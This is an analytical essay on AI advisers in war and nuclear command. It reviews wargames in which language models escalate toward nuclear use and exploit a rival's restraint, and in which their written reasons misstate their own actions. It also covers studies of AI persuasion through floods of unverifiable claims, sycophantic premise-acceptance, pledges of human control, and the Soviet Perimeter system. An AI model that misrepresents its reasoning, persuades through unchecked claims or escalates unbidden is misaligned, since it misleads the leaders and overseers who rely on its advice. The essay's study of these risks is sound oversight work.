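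No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Escalation was also an ineffective way to make the other side back down, since the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

### Earlier experiments and the Taiwan exercise

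Older models also escalated in two experiments from 2024 that Payne describes. Rivera and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, the framing of the scenario strongly affected them, and they could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

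The newer models in Payne's games seem to have overcome the last of these weaknesses, because their assessments of each rival were distinct and mostly accurate. They still reacted strongly to framing, as the deadlines show. Understanding their opponents better did not make them more peaceful, and Claude and Gemini often used that understanding to exploit GPT-5.2's restraint.

An exercise at George Mason University in December 2023 had the opposite result. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the scenario, in which an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces block the ships that come to help. A group of people played a committee of senior American security officials, and GPT-4, with no special training, played the same committee separately. Staff of the university's National Security Institute played China against each.

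The humans threatened force, used offensive cyber operations, imposed broad sanctions and escorted ships through the strait. GPT-4 mostly recommended high-level talks and tried to limit the confrontation, though late in the game it signalled that it might escalate. China backed down against the humans, but when it faced GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan.

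Jaffer and Jones think GPT-4's caution encouraged the attack. It may have, but they ran only one game, Americans played China, and the China team was not fully separated from the human committee's discussions. The humans had also privately decided not to defend Kinmen and Matsu by force, so their firmness worked partly because China never tested it.

### Why the results differ

The models received very different instructions. Payne told his models that they were national leaders and gave them personalities, including one described as unpredictable. In one scenario, he told the model playing a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. In the Taiwan exercise, GPT-4 played generic committee members instead. But the instructions cannot explain all of the models' behaviour. Under the same rules, Gemini presented unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of its turns, while GPT-5.2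 never did.

Scoring also matters. Every one of Payne's games had a winner, even those that reached all-out nuclear war, and a side that was behind at the deadline lost for good, so a player trying to win had little reason to concede anything. The George Mason exercise had no score, and its organisers compared the two committees' decisions afterwards.

The model version probably mattered too, and the human players suspected that GPT-4's built-in safeguards had made it cautious. But age alone does not explain why some models were cautious and others aggressive. Rivera and colleagues published their results a month after the Taiwan exercise, so the aggressive models they tested dated from 2023 or earlier, as GPT-4 did.

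In both sets of games, opponents took advantage of restraint. GPT-5.2 without a deadline played rather like GPT-4 in the Taiwan exercise, and both lost ground to a bolder side. Restraint may still have been the right choice, because a government might reasonably prefer losing two islands to running a serious risk of nuclear war, and neither set of games compared those outcomes.

A government would therefore be unwise to buy or reject a model because of its reputation for caution or aggression. Officials would learn more by giving the model the same crisis several times, with the deadline removed or the two countries' positions swapped, to see whether its recommendation changes. If it changes a great deal, they should give it little weight.

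### Persuasion

In all of these games the models made the decisions themselves. An adviser can affect the outcome only by influencing the person who decides. One way to do that is to argue well, and models are now very good at that.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political. The strongest human persuaders were elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. After two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI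 that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to an AI system raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, more than three times the 6.6 pence that professional canvassers achieved.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the experimenters limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims closely predicted how far people changed their views, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which were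 false.

A leader with ten minutes cannot check 37 claims. Her staff could limit a model's advice to a few claims, each with its source, which would reduce the model's persuasive advantage and leave time for checking. The persuasive effect fades from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but in a crisis the leader may have to decide within minutes, before it has faded.

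These results probably overstate how easily a model could sway a head of government. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake in the policy questions, and a leader has advisers who can object. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0 among those who knew less. The experimenters had instructed the AI to persuade, which a government would not normally ask of an advisory system, but whoever supplies or secretly alters the system might.

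### Agreement and the choice of options

An adviser can also gain influence by agreeing with the leader. AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model can do this without flattery, by accepting the premise of a question. A prime minister who asks "How do we stop the attack they are preparing?" has assumed that an attack is coming, and a model that is sensitive to framing will probably build its answer on that assumption. He may then take the answer as independent support for his view, although he supplied the main premise. Kristersson's "second opinion" would have the same weakness if his questions revealed the first opinion.

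The evidence on this kind of selective trust is weaker than that on persuasion. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop described it, but nobody measured how much it changed their decisions. An aide who does not know the leader's opinion could write the questions, which would at least keep that opinion out of them.

An AI system's influence may be hardest to notice when it controls which options a leader sees, because she cannot consider those left out. In Payne's games the models never chose a concession. If a model with the same tendency drew up a shortlist of three responses, all three might be forms of pressure, and the leader could choose freely among them without learning that she had another option. The reported use of Maven has a similar limit. A ranked list of targets helps a commander decide what to strike next, but it does not include the option to stop striking.

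Vold, a contributor to Erskine and Miller's collection, argues that AI systems could improve strategic reasoning by limiting and ranking the possible courses of action, and could offset human fatigue. The Taiwan exercise supports also using AI to add options. GPT-4 proposed evacuation plans and a public communications campaign that the human committee had not considered. Jaffer and Jones report that the humans would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had raised them during the game.

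It is safer for an AI system to add options than to remove them, because people can reject a bad suggestion but cannot consider an option they never saw. When there is only time for a shortlist, a standing rule could require the list to include waiting and at least one concession, and to briefly note what the system left out.

### Endorsing what nobody can audit

Erskine and Miller's worry that leaders will merely endorse machine outputs also applies to nuclear weapons, even though governments broadly agree that a human must decide whether to use them. AI may still supply most of what that person bases the decision on, including the data, the conclusions and the recommendation. The government might afterwards be unable to explain, or even fully understand, why it had gone to war.

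A model's written reasons are not a reliable check on its advice. On one turn in Payne's games, Claude wrote in its assessment that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", yet on the same turn it moved up to a strategic nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 described its expanded nuclear campaign as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". A leader who read these explanations without looking closely at the actions would have thought the advice more careful than it was.

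Payne's results also support Erskine and Miller's expectation that rival agencies' systems will contradict each other, because three models playing under the same rules behaved very differently. Merging the systems' assessments into one recommendation might leave only the points on which they agree. Agencies could avoid such conflicts by all using the same model, but their reports might then agree only because they shared the model's faults.

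A change of supplier could also alter the advice unintentionally. The Express Tribune reports that the government ended its contracts with Anthropic because the company would not allow its tools to be used for fully automated strikes or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute was not about how well Claude assessed a crisis compared with Grok, which Payne did not test. A leader who had learned how far to rely on one model would need to be told that it had been replaced, and would then have to learn how far to rely on the new one.

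### Are human advisers any better?

Human advisers have many of the same faults. They flatter leaders, leave out options they dislike, cite intelligence that nobody else in the room can check, and give advice when they are exhausted. American agencies were rivals long before they had AI. In the Taiwan exercise, it was the human committee that was more aggressive and overlooked useful options.

Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, regardless of whether a human or a machine gave it.

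This reply is right that a leader would not get sound advice just by removing the machines, but it does not show that a model is an adequate substitute for a person. A leader can ask a general how he knows something and notice when he hesitates. She may have seen his judgement tested over years, and she can dismiss him. A general's mistake also affects only his own advice, while a fault in widely used software can affect every recommendation it produces. Feldstein warned O'Connor that design flaws could cause outsized problems for this reason, and that operators have very little time to review what the systems propose.

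Machines have an advantage in record-keeping. Payne's games produced about 780,000 words of written reasoning, roughly three times the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. Investigators can also run a model again with one fact changed, which they cannot do with a minister. These records are useful only if someone examines them and publishes the results. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Almost nine months later, the Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings.

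## Who holds final authority, and what makes it real?

In the United States, the president alone may order the use of nuclear weapons. He can consult the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but he does not need their consent or Congress's. No statute explicitly grants this power. It comes from his constitutional role as commander-in-chief and from the procedures the armed forces have built around that role. China also gives the power to one person. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch under China's "Chairman Responsibility System".

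These arrangements determine who gives the order, but not how much of the reasoning behind it may come from a machine. Since 2022, several governments have made promises about the machine's role in that reasoning, and these promises differ more than they first appear to.

### What governments have promised

In mid-2021 Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the United States declare it would not use AI for nuclear decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials, he recalls that people at the Defense Department found the idea weird and asked why anyone would do that. He thinks the declaration got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of American nuclear policy, almost because officials had more important things to argue about.

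The sentence is a promise to keep a person in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon repeated it in its 2024 guidance on nuclear employment, as Erskine and Miller note. The word "informing" extends the promise from the order to the assessments that lead up to it. Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that nuclear decision-making includes assessment, review and consultation. But the sentence does not ban AI from warning systems. McGuire calls reading it as a ban "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to be very useful in those systems. On a fair reading, software may detect a missile, but a person must examine the warning before it reaches the president.

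France, Britain and the United States made a joint version of the promise in 2022, in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They pledged to "maintain human control and involvement" for the same kinds of action. In 2023, the first draft of an American declaration on military AI invited other governments to do the same. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) points out that the published version leaves this out.

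On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council under Biden, welcomes the statement but says "I wouldn't call it an agreement". The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and advice on which that decision rests.

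In 2024 Congress also passed a law declaring it American policy that AI should leave intact the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A declaration of policy is weaker than a ban, and "in execution" covers carrying out an order rather than deciding on one. A president can rewrite the Pentagon's guidance on his own but needs Congress to change a statute, so the American commitment that is hardest to remove does not cover a machine's advice.

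The Trump administration has kept the executive promise. Its report to the 2026 NPT conference says it will retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". This omits the earlier phrase "all actions critical to", so a government might claim that one human somewhere in the process is enough, rather than one at every critical step.

Russia has made no comparable pledge. In its report of May 2026, which Kimball quotes, it says it ensures that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", and calls this "an immutable constant". The statement describes what Russia says it already does, and does not reserve any particular decision for a person. It could even cover Perimeter, since people switch that system on and officers in a bunker send the orders.

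| Text | What it reserves for people | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022, repeated in 2024 and, more loosely, in 2026 | A place in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Executive policy, which a president can change |
| France, Britain and the US, 2022 | Control of the same actions, and involvement in them | Political promise |
| US statute, 2024 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Declaration of policy in law |
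| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching sentences in two accounts of a meeting |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Control and oversight of the whole command system | Recommendation |
| Russia, May 2026 | A "decisive role" | Description of its practice |

The broadest text is UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. These are the network of sensors, people and links through which a leader receives warnings and sends orders. The resolution also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". However, the Assembly cannot bind states on such a matter.

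Every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The Assembly's disarmament committee voted 115 to 8 in favour on 6 November 2025, with 44 abstentions. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia voted no, and Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* adds France, Israel and North Korea. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists a vote of 118 to 9, also with 44 abstentions, which appears to be the full Assembly's in December.

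France and the United States voted against a demand that resembles their own 2022 promise. They may have objected to its scope, which covers entire command systems instead of the actions critical to a decision, or to its premise that nuclear weapons should eventually disappear. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026.

Even states that agree on human control may not mean the same thing by it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that governments have yet to define which specific actions must stay under human oversight. They also define the command system differently. In China the term refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and directing forces. The United States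 had not turned its promise of human control into instructions by early 2025, when a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) concluded that no government guidance existed to manage or constrain AI in nuclear command.

### Many rules for weapons, few for advice

Outside the nuclear field, governments have promised much less. According to Erskine and Miller, attempts to regulate military AI deal mostly with weapons used once a war has begun, and rarely with software that informs the decision to begin one. A UN group of government experts discusses lethal autonomous weapons. The American declaration of 2023, which 51 countries signed that November, discusses military AI as weapons systems and refers to humanitarian law, which governs how states fight. The UN Charter, which was not written for software, governs whether they may fight at all.

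If a language model forecast that a neighbour would invade within a week and recommended that the cabinet strike first, the UN Charter would still determine whether the strike was lawful. But no international rule would require ministers to check the forecast, or even to record that a machine had made it. Erskine and Miller also worry about automated self-defence, in which uncrewed submarines or an automatic response to a cyberattack could start a war before any minister had decided to act.

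They give several reasons for the neglect. Advisory software doesn't look like part of the chain of steps that ends in a killing. The same software has civilian uses, cabinets deliberate in secret, and governments are reluctant to accept limits on how they decide to go to war. The danger is also still partly speculative, so negotiators can easily put off dealing with it.

The neglect matters because armed forces are adopting AI fastest in these uses. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority while it adopts AI for planning, intelligence analysis and operations. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American interest in "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict a missile launch and disable the missile beforehand. A conventional strike or cyberattack on an adversary's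 nuclear missiles could start a nuclear war, but it would not count as using nuclear weapons. The pledges of human control therefore don't apply to it, even if the decision is based on a machine's prediction.

International talks on military AI have made some progress. In September 2024, 61 states at a summit in Seoul supported a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the first UN meeting on military AI followed in Geneva in June 2026. Kimball calls the discussions there inconclusive and says the summit series that included Seoul lacks American, Russian and Chinese support.

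A treaty on advisory software would face a difficulty that weapons treaties do not, because the same model may assess an adversary's intentions and draft a minister's letters. Regulating the decision would be easier than regulating the software. A government could, without another state's agreement, require its own cabinet to record what a machine contributed to any decision to use force, who checked that contribution, and what they checked it against.

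### The developer's claim

The company that supplies a model writes its terms of use, trains it to accept some requests and refuse others, and may be able to alter it later. In early 2026, a public dispute arose over how much say this gives the company in a government's decisions.

Diplomatic Courier (2026) published an account by James Nicolay, an army special operations veteran who runs a company building AI for national security. On 3 January, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Press reports said the forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid, through Palantir. An Anthropic employee reportedly asked Palantir how Claude had been used, because Anthropic did not know. On Tuesday 24 February, the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until Friday to cooperate with defence priorities. If it refused, the Pentagon might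 cancel its contracts, label it a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

Anthropic had kept two limits on its models, barring their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On the Thursday, its chief executive said that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demands. The Express Tribune later reported that the government had ended its contracts with Anthropic and turned to xAI's Grok. American forces were still using Claude in March, however, in the war with Iran that began the day after the deadline.

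The government has a serious case. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a commander cannot plan around software whose supplier might restrict it during an operation. Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), an opinion piece by a former nuclear war planner, argues that the United States should refuse to depend on closed corporate systems that unelected executives can switch off. Erskine and Miller, who approach the matter differently, also think such dependence begins to challenge the state's monopoly on the legitimate use of force.

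The company argues that a supplier may refuse to take part in what it considers wrong, and that it knows better than its customers where its product fails. Its refusal also leaves the government free to buy from a competitor. Few public rules covered these uses, so contract terms were among the only written limits on them.

Those limits are a poor substitute for law, however, because companies can change them. Nicolay notes that on the day of the ultimatum Anthropic released a weaker version of its safety policy, and that its chief science officer said the company would not make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Erskine and Miller list other reversals. OpenAI dropped its general prohibition on military uses in January 2024 but still forbade weapons development. Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Meta formally kept its ban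 but let partners offer versions of its model under looser terms.

Anthropic never held final legal authority, since it could neither order nor forbid an operation. It had some practical control over what its software would do, but lost it when the government changed suppliers. The practical disagreement may also have been smaller than the quarrel suggests. If humans always made the final decisions on what to shoot, as Admiral Cooper said, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have hindered his forces, and the two sides were mainly disputing who could change the rule.

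When a government signs a contract for a model, it can settle which requests the model will refuse, who can alter it, and how much notice the armed forces will get, so that it doesn't first learn of a refusal during a crisis. It should also be able to keep working if it has to switch to a second supplier or do without one.

### What a real decision requires

The pledges protect final authority. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a November article in the Arms Control Association's journal *Arms Control Today*, argues that states must now turn this broad principle into operational safeguards. Published proposals differ in detail, but together they suggest that a person has effective control only if she has time, independent evidence, machine output she can understand, the power to stop what is happening, clear personal responsibility, and practice.

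The time a leader has to decide depends more on weapons than on computers. Resolution 80/23 warns that AI could produce "shortened action and response windows". Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time whatever software they used. Otherwise, if a faster warning system saves two minutes, a leader may lose them again because her own military expects a faster answer.

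Independent evidence is evidence that reaches the decision-maker without passing through the machine she is judging. In the 1979 alarm, officers had direct lines to the sensors. Such lines are still needed when an AI system merges every source into one picture, because merging data in this way "may create false confidence", as Shanahan warns in a passage quoted by Kimball. Agahi draws the same lesson from the bombing of the school in Minab, where she thinks the danger was relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately verifying the underlying intelligence. The easiest way to keep evidence independent is to assign one officer to consult the original source without using the merged picture at all.

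For a machine's output to be intelligible, a leader needs to know what its conclusion rests on and what would change it. She does not need to know how a neural network works, any more than she needs to know how a general's brain does. Chinese experts share this concern. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a specialist in Shanghai, who argues that opaque AI in facilities such as nuclear control systems complicates decisions and raises doubts about the system during emergencies.

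Kimball's most concrete proposals concern the power to stop. He wants "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block any step towards nuclear use that a human had not approved. AI that assists with warning would stay physically disconnected from launch authority. A physical gap is safer than a setting in a program, because an intruder or a careless update could change the setting without anyone noticing. A person must also be able to halt an operation that has already begun, which is why the American promise covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. (Powers to shut down a private company's system are a different matter.)

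The Townhall article insists that a named human remain accountable, because "'The model recommended it' is not a chain of command". It also calls for audit trails, testing before deployment, and dual control wherever the harm would be irreversible. The government has to name this person and a substitute beforehand, and should choose someone senior enough to delay a decision. Otherwise, responsibility may fall to whoever happened to be at the console.

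Finally, people lose skills they do not use. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study for the British Foreign Office, concludes that personnel must remain able to challenge machine outputs and to operate when systems degrade. Staff could practise with the software switched off, as well as with the faulty recommendations that help against automation bias. The leader has to attend too, because a president who sends a deputy to every exercise will be the least practised person in the room in a real crisis.

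If one of these conditions fails, the others can become useless. The minister with the flood forecast had the power to refuse, but no evidence apart from the forecast.

### What another state can check

A government can adopt all of this for its own safety. It would gain more if its adversaries did too and it could tell that they had. Vaddi says the hard part of making the shared statements real is finding out how each country is building AI into its military, which both countries keep secret. One of Lin's five principles for AI in nuclear forces is that international agreements are difficult to verify.

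| Requirement | What another state might observe | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Numbers and types of missiles, bombers and submarines, which show roughly how much a state could lose by waiting | The deadline its leaders actually work to |
| Independent evidence | Warning satellites and large radars | Whether all their data pass through one computer |
| Intelligible output | Almost nothing | What the leader's screen shows |
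| Power to stop | Published design rules, perhaps a demonstration | Whether the system in service follows them |
| A named person | Laws and published doctrine | Secret delegations of authority |
| Rehearsal | Large military exercises | Whether leaders take part and ever overrule the machine |

States can verify the condition of forces far more easily than the behaviour of software. Even if inspectors confirmed that a program waits for human approval, an engineer could remove that step the next day. The Townhall article therefore calls for treaties that cover observable behaviour, military deployments, computing power and prohibited missions, and dismisses inspecting every line of code as a fantasy. Kimball proposes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers, which he says they could verify largely by satellite and other remote means.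 A freeze would not change anyone's software, but it might reduce the fear of a disarming first strike, which is a main reason for wanting software that responds in seconds.

Leaders may keep their promise of human control even though nobody can verify it. AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to hand consequential decisions to any other person or machine. This is a good reason to expect them to keep final authority, even without a pledge, but a much weaker reason to expect them to keep effective control. A leader who relies on a machine's assessment still gives the order and may feel as powerful as ever.

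Regular reporting could help a little with the rest. Kimball suggests that nuclear states tell a standing group of government experts what AI tools their command systems use and what safeguards surround them. States could lie or leave things out, but a state that has to describe its safeguards must first work out what they are, and its answers would give other governments specifics to ask about.

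### The human as a rubber stamp

Critics object that the person in the loop will approve whatever the machine proposes. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of options generated by an algorithm. The Patriot operators who approved firing on friendly aircraft show that people can defer to much simpler systems too. Kimball accepts the point and calls the human in the loop necessary but clearly insufficient.

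The arrangement may also put blame in the wrong place. An operator who had half a minute and one screen can be blamed for a fault that the designers built in. Erskine and Miller describe the opposite danger, that leaders get themselves "off the moral hook" by treating software as though it could bear responsibility. After a disaster, the cabinet could blame the machine while its manufacturer blames the person who approved its output.

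This is a strong objection to a badly designed approval step, but removing the step would not solve the problem. Even a poorly informed person may notice a gross error, as officers did in June 1980 when the numbers on their screens made no sense. An agency can also test whether its officials do more than approve whatever the machine recommends by planting, say, 20 wrong recommendations in a year's exercises. If officials reject 15 of them, the approval step is a real safeguard, but if they reject only one, the agency should stop describing the step as human control.

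Blame can fall on the people who had effective control rather than on whoever gave the final approval. The RAF inquiry into the Tornado shootdown criticised the computer's criteria and the Army's training, both of which reflected choices other people had made long before that night. A government could require a senior official to certify in advance that the operator who must approve an action will have the time and evidence needed to refuse it. The official would then be accountable for that arrangement, and the operator only for how he used it.

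### One person with sole authority

Keeping the decision with a human does not make it safe, because the human may be drunk, ill, enraged or wrong. Kimball observes that the world is already at risk from a handful of leaders who may act irrationally. A pledge of human control does not reduce that risk and may divert attention from it.

Requiring a second person's consent would prevent some wrongful launches but also block some justified ones. Suppose that a president would wrongly order a launch in 10 per cent of serious false alarms, and that a second official would wrongly agree in 10 per cent. If they judge independently, requiring both cuts wrongful launches to 1 per cent of such alarms. But if each would also wrongly refuse 10 per cent of justified launches, the chance that at least one refuses rises to 19 per cent. Designers of sensors face the same trade-off between false alarms and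 missed attacks. The reduction in wrongful launches also depends on the two officials judging independently. If both have read the same machine's assessment, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second may add very little protection.

Defenders of sole authority stress the 19 per cent. They argue that an adversary who thought an official might block retaliation could be more tempted to attack, and that finding a second person takes time. Their argument is strongest for retaliation and weak for first use, when no missile is in the air and the president can usually wait an hour. A government could therefore require consent for first use and leave retaliation to the president alone. Launch on warning is hard to classify because the president would believe he was retaliating, but would be starting the war if the alarm were false. A cautious rule would treat any launch as first use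 until a warhead had exploded, though a state with vulnerable forces would probably reject it.

Others would give the lone leader better help from machines. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only minutes to decide already faces terrible constraints, and that an AI tool could let him compare the military effects and civilian deaths of alternative strikes more carefully than he can today. The essay concedes that a large team of experienced advisers with hours or days might still do better, but the tool would not replace them.

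Kimball would prohibit nearly the same thing, since he opposes AI-assisted selection of nuclear targets. The comparison with present practice is fair but limited. A tool that steered a president to the option with fewer deaths would be valuable if he were certain to strike. But comparing only strikes presupposes the decision to strike, and precise casualty figures could make a "limited" nuclear attack look manageable. Planners could run most of these comparisons in peacetime, when people have months to check the results, and give the president a short list that includes waiting.

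### If the leaders are dead

A rule that only the president may decide does not work if nobody can reach the president or his successors. In the ChinaTalk interview, host Jordan Schneider imagines a Soviet strike on Washington in the 1950s that leaves the twenty-fifth person in the line of succession in charge, probably without a telephone. The danger outlasted the Cold War. The New Republic reports that the American and Israeli strikes of 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader and large parts of its security cabinet, and credits AI-assisted intelligence with making this possible. Other governments have surely drawn conclusions about their own leaders' safety.

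One response is to delegate the authority in advance. Most of the pledges would allow it. Biden and Xi promised human control without specifying which human, so a colonel with a sealed order and a launch key would qualify. A state could keep such a pledge while greatly increasing the number of people able to start a nuclear war.

How much delegation a state needs depends on what would survive an attack. According to ChinaTalk's introduction to the interview, Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Whether or not that is right about Russia, a government can wait for a successor if its submarines and alternative command posts will outlast the first strike, but not if it expects to lose everything within minutes. Telling a government in the second position to rely on its constitution will therefore not reassure it.

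When leaders must delegate authority, they can give it to people and keep it narrow. It might take effect only after confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with every lawful successor, require several officers to agree, and lapse as soon as contact returns. A machine could check these conditions too, but it would have to infer the leaders' deaths from signs such as silence on communication lines, which a technical failure can also cause. Officers who hear nothing can try another channel or decide to wait another hour. They may still judge badly, since they would be frightened and poorly informed.

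Delegating launch authority in advance can reduce the pressure on a leader to act quickly. If he is confident that others will retaliate after his death, he has less reason to launch on an alarm. But every officer who holds such authority could misuse it or misread the conditions, during any false alarm as well as in a real attack.

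## Should a government give in to a threat that a machine will carry out?

A state can prepare for the death of its leaders by delegating launch authority to officers or by automating launch. It could also use an automated system to threaten an adversary into giving way. A leader who receives such a threat has to estimate what the machine will do if she refuses and if she complies, since an unreliable machine might fire either way. She should concede only if conceding reduces the danger enough to justify what she gives up, including whatever the threatener will demand next.

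### Tying one's own hands

Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an action, whereas compellence uses one to make an adversary do something, such as withdraw its troops or abandon an ally. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Horowitz explain why most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence. Giving in to a threat is embarrassing because others can see it. People also tend to be more determined to defend the status quo than to change it, and a concession can leave a country weaker when the next demand comes.

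The target of a nuclear threat may also reasonably think it is a bluff, because firing at a country that can retaliate would be close to suicide. The political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann studied the historical record and found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

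The economist Thomas Schelling suggested how such a threat could become believable. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each would rather lose than crash, so neither can easily convince the other that he will keep going. But if one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees it happen and can still swerve.

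Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell his example of two mountaineers roped together. If one threatens to jump unless the other does as he asks, the threat is hard to believe because both would die. But he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and his partner may give in to end the risk. Unlike the driver, the climber making the threat can still stop.

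An automated launch system could make a threat more credible in two ways. If its owner cannot override it, he can no longer back down, and if it might fire by mistake, he also accepts the risk of an accidental attack. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that other ways of committing oneself, such as public threats or delegation to officers, still leave a person who must choose to fire and may refuse. A computer will fire however terrible the consequences, unless its programmers made it take them into account. But people still have to build the system, switch it on and leave it on, so automation moves the human decision earlier but does not remove it.

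### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, because its leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, date its approval to 1974 and its deployment to 1985. The fullest early description in English came from Bruce Blair, who interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it and checked key details with American officials. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, and later accounts describe roughly this sequence:

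1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, sent a special radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. This switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as light, radiation, ground shocks and changes in air pressure.
3. If the sensors registered an explosion, the system checked whether its communication links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and there was no further sign of attack for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut down, according to a *Wired* article quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*.
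4. If the links were dead, either the equipment or a few officers in a bunker issued the order to launch.
5. The order fired command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. They flew over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast launch signals, and the missiles then fired without any action by local crews.

The accounts agree that people had to switch the system on, but they disagree about the fourth step. Blair wrote that a small team carried out certain mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the system passed launch authority to a lower-level official in the bunker. *If you would understand anything, observe its beginning and its development* (2009), posted on Daily Kos, describes three or four duty officers with a checklist that asked whether the switch was on, whether the lines to the leadership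 were dead, and whether there was evidence of nuclear strikes. It adds that the Soviets planned a version without the officers but dropped it as too risky.

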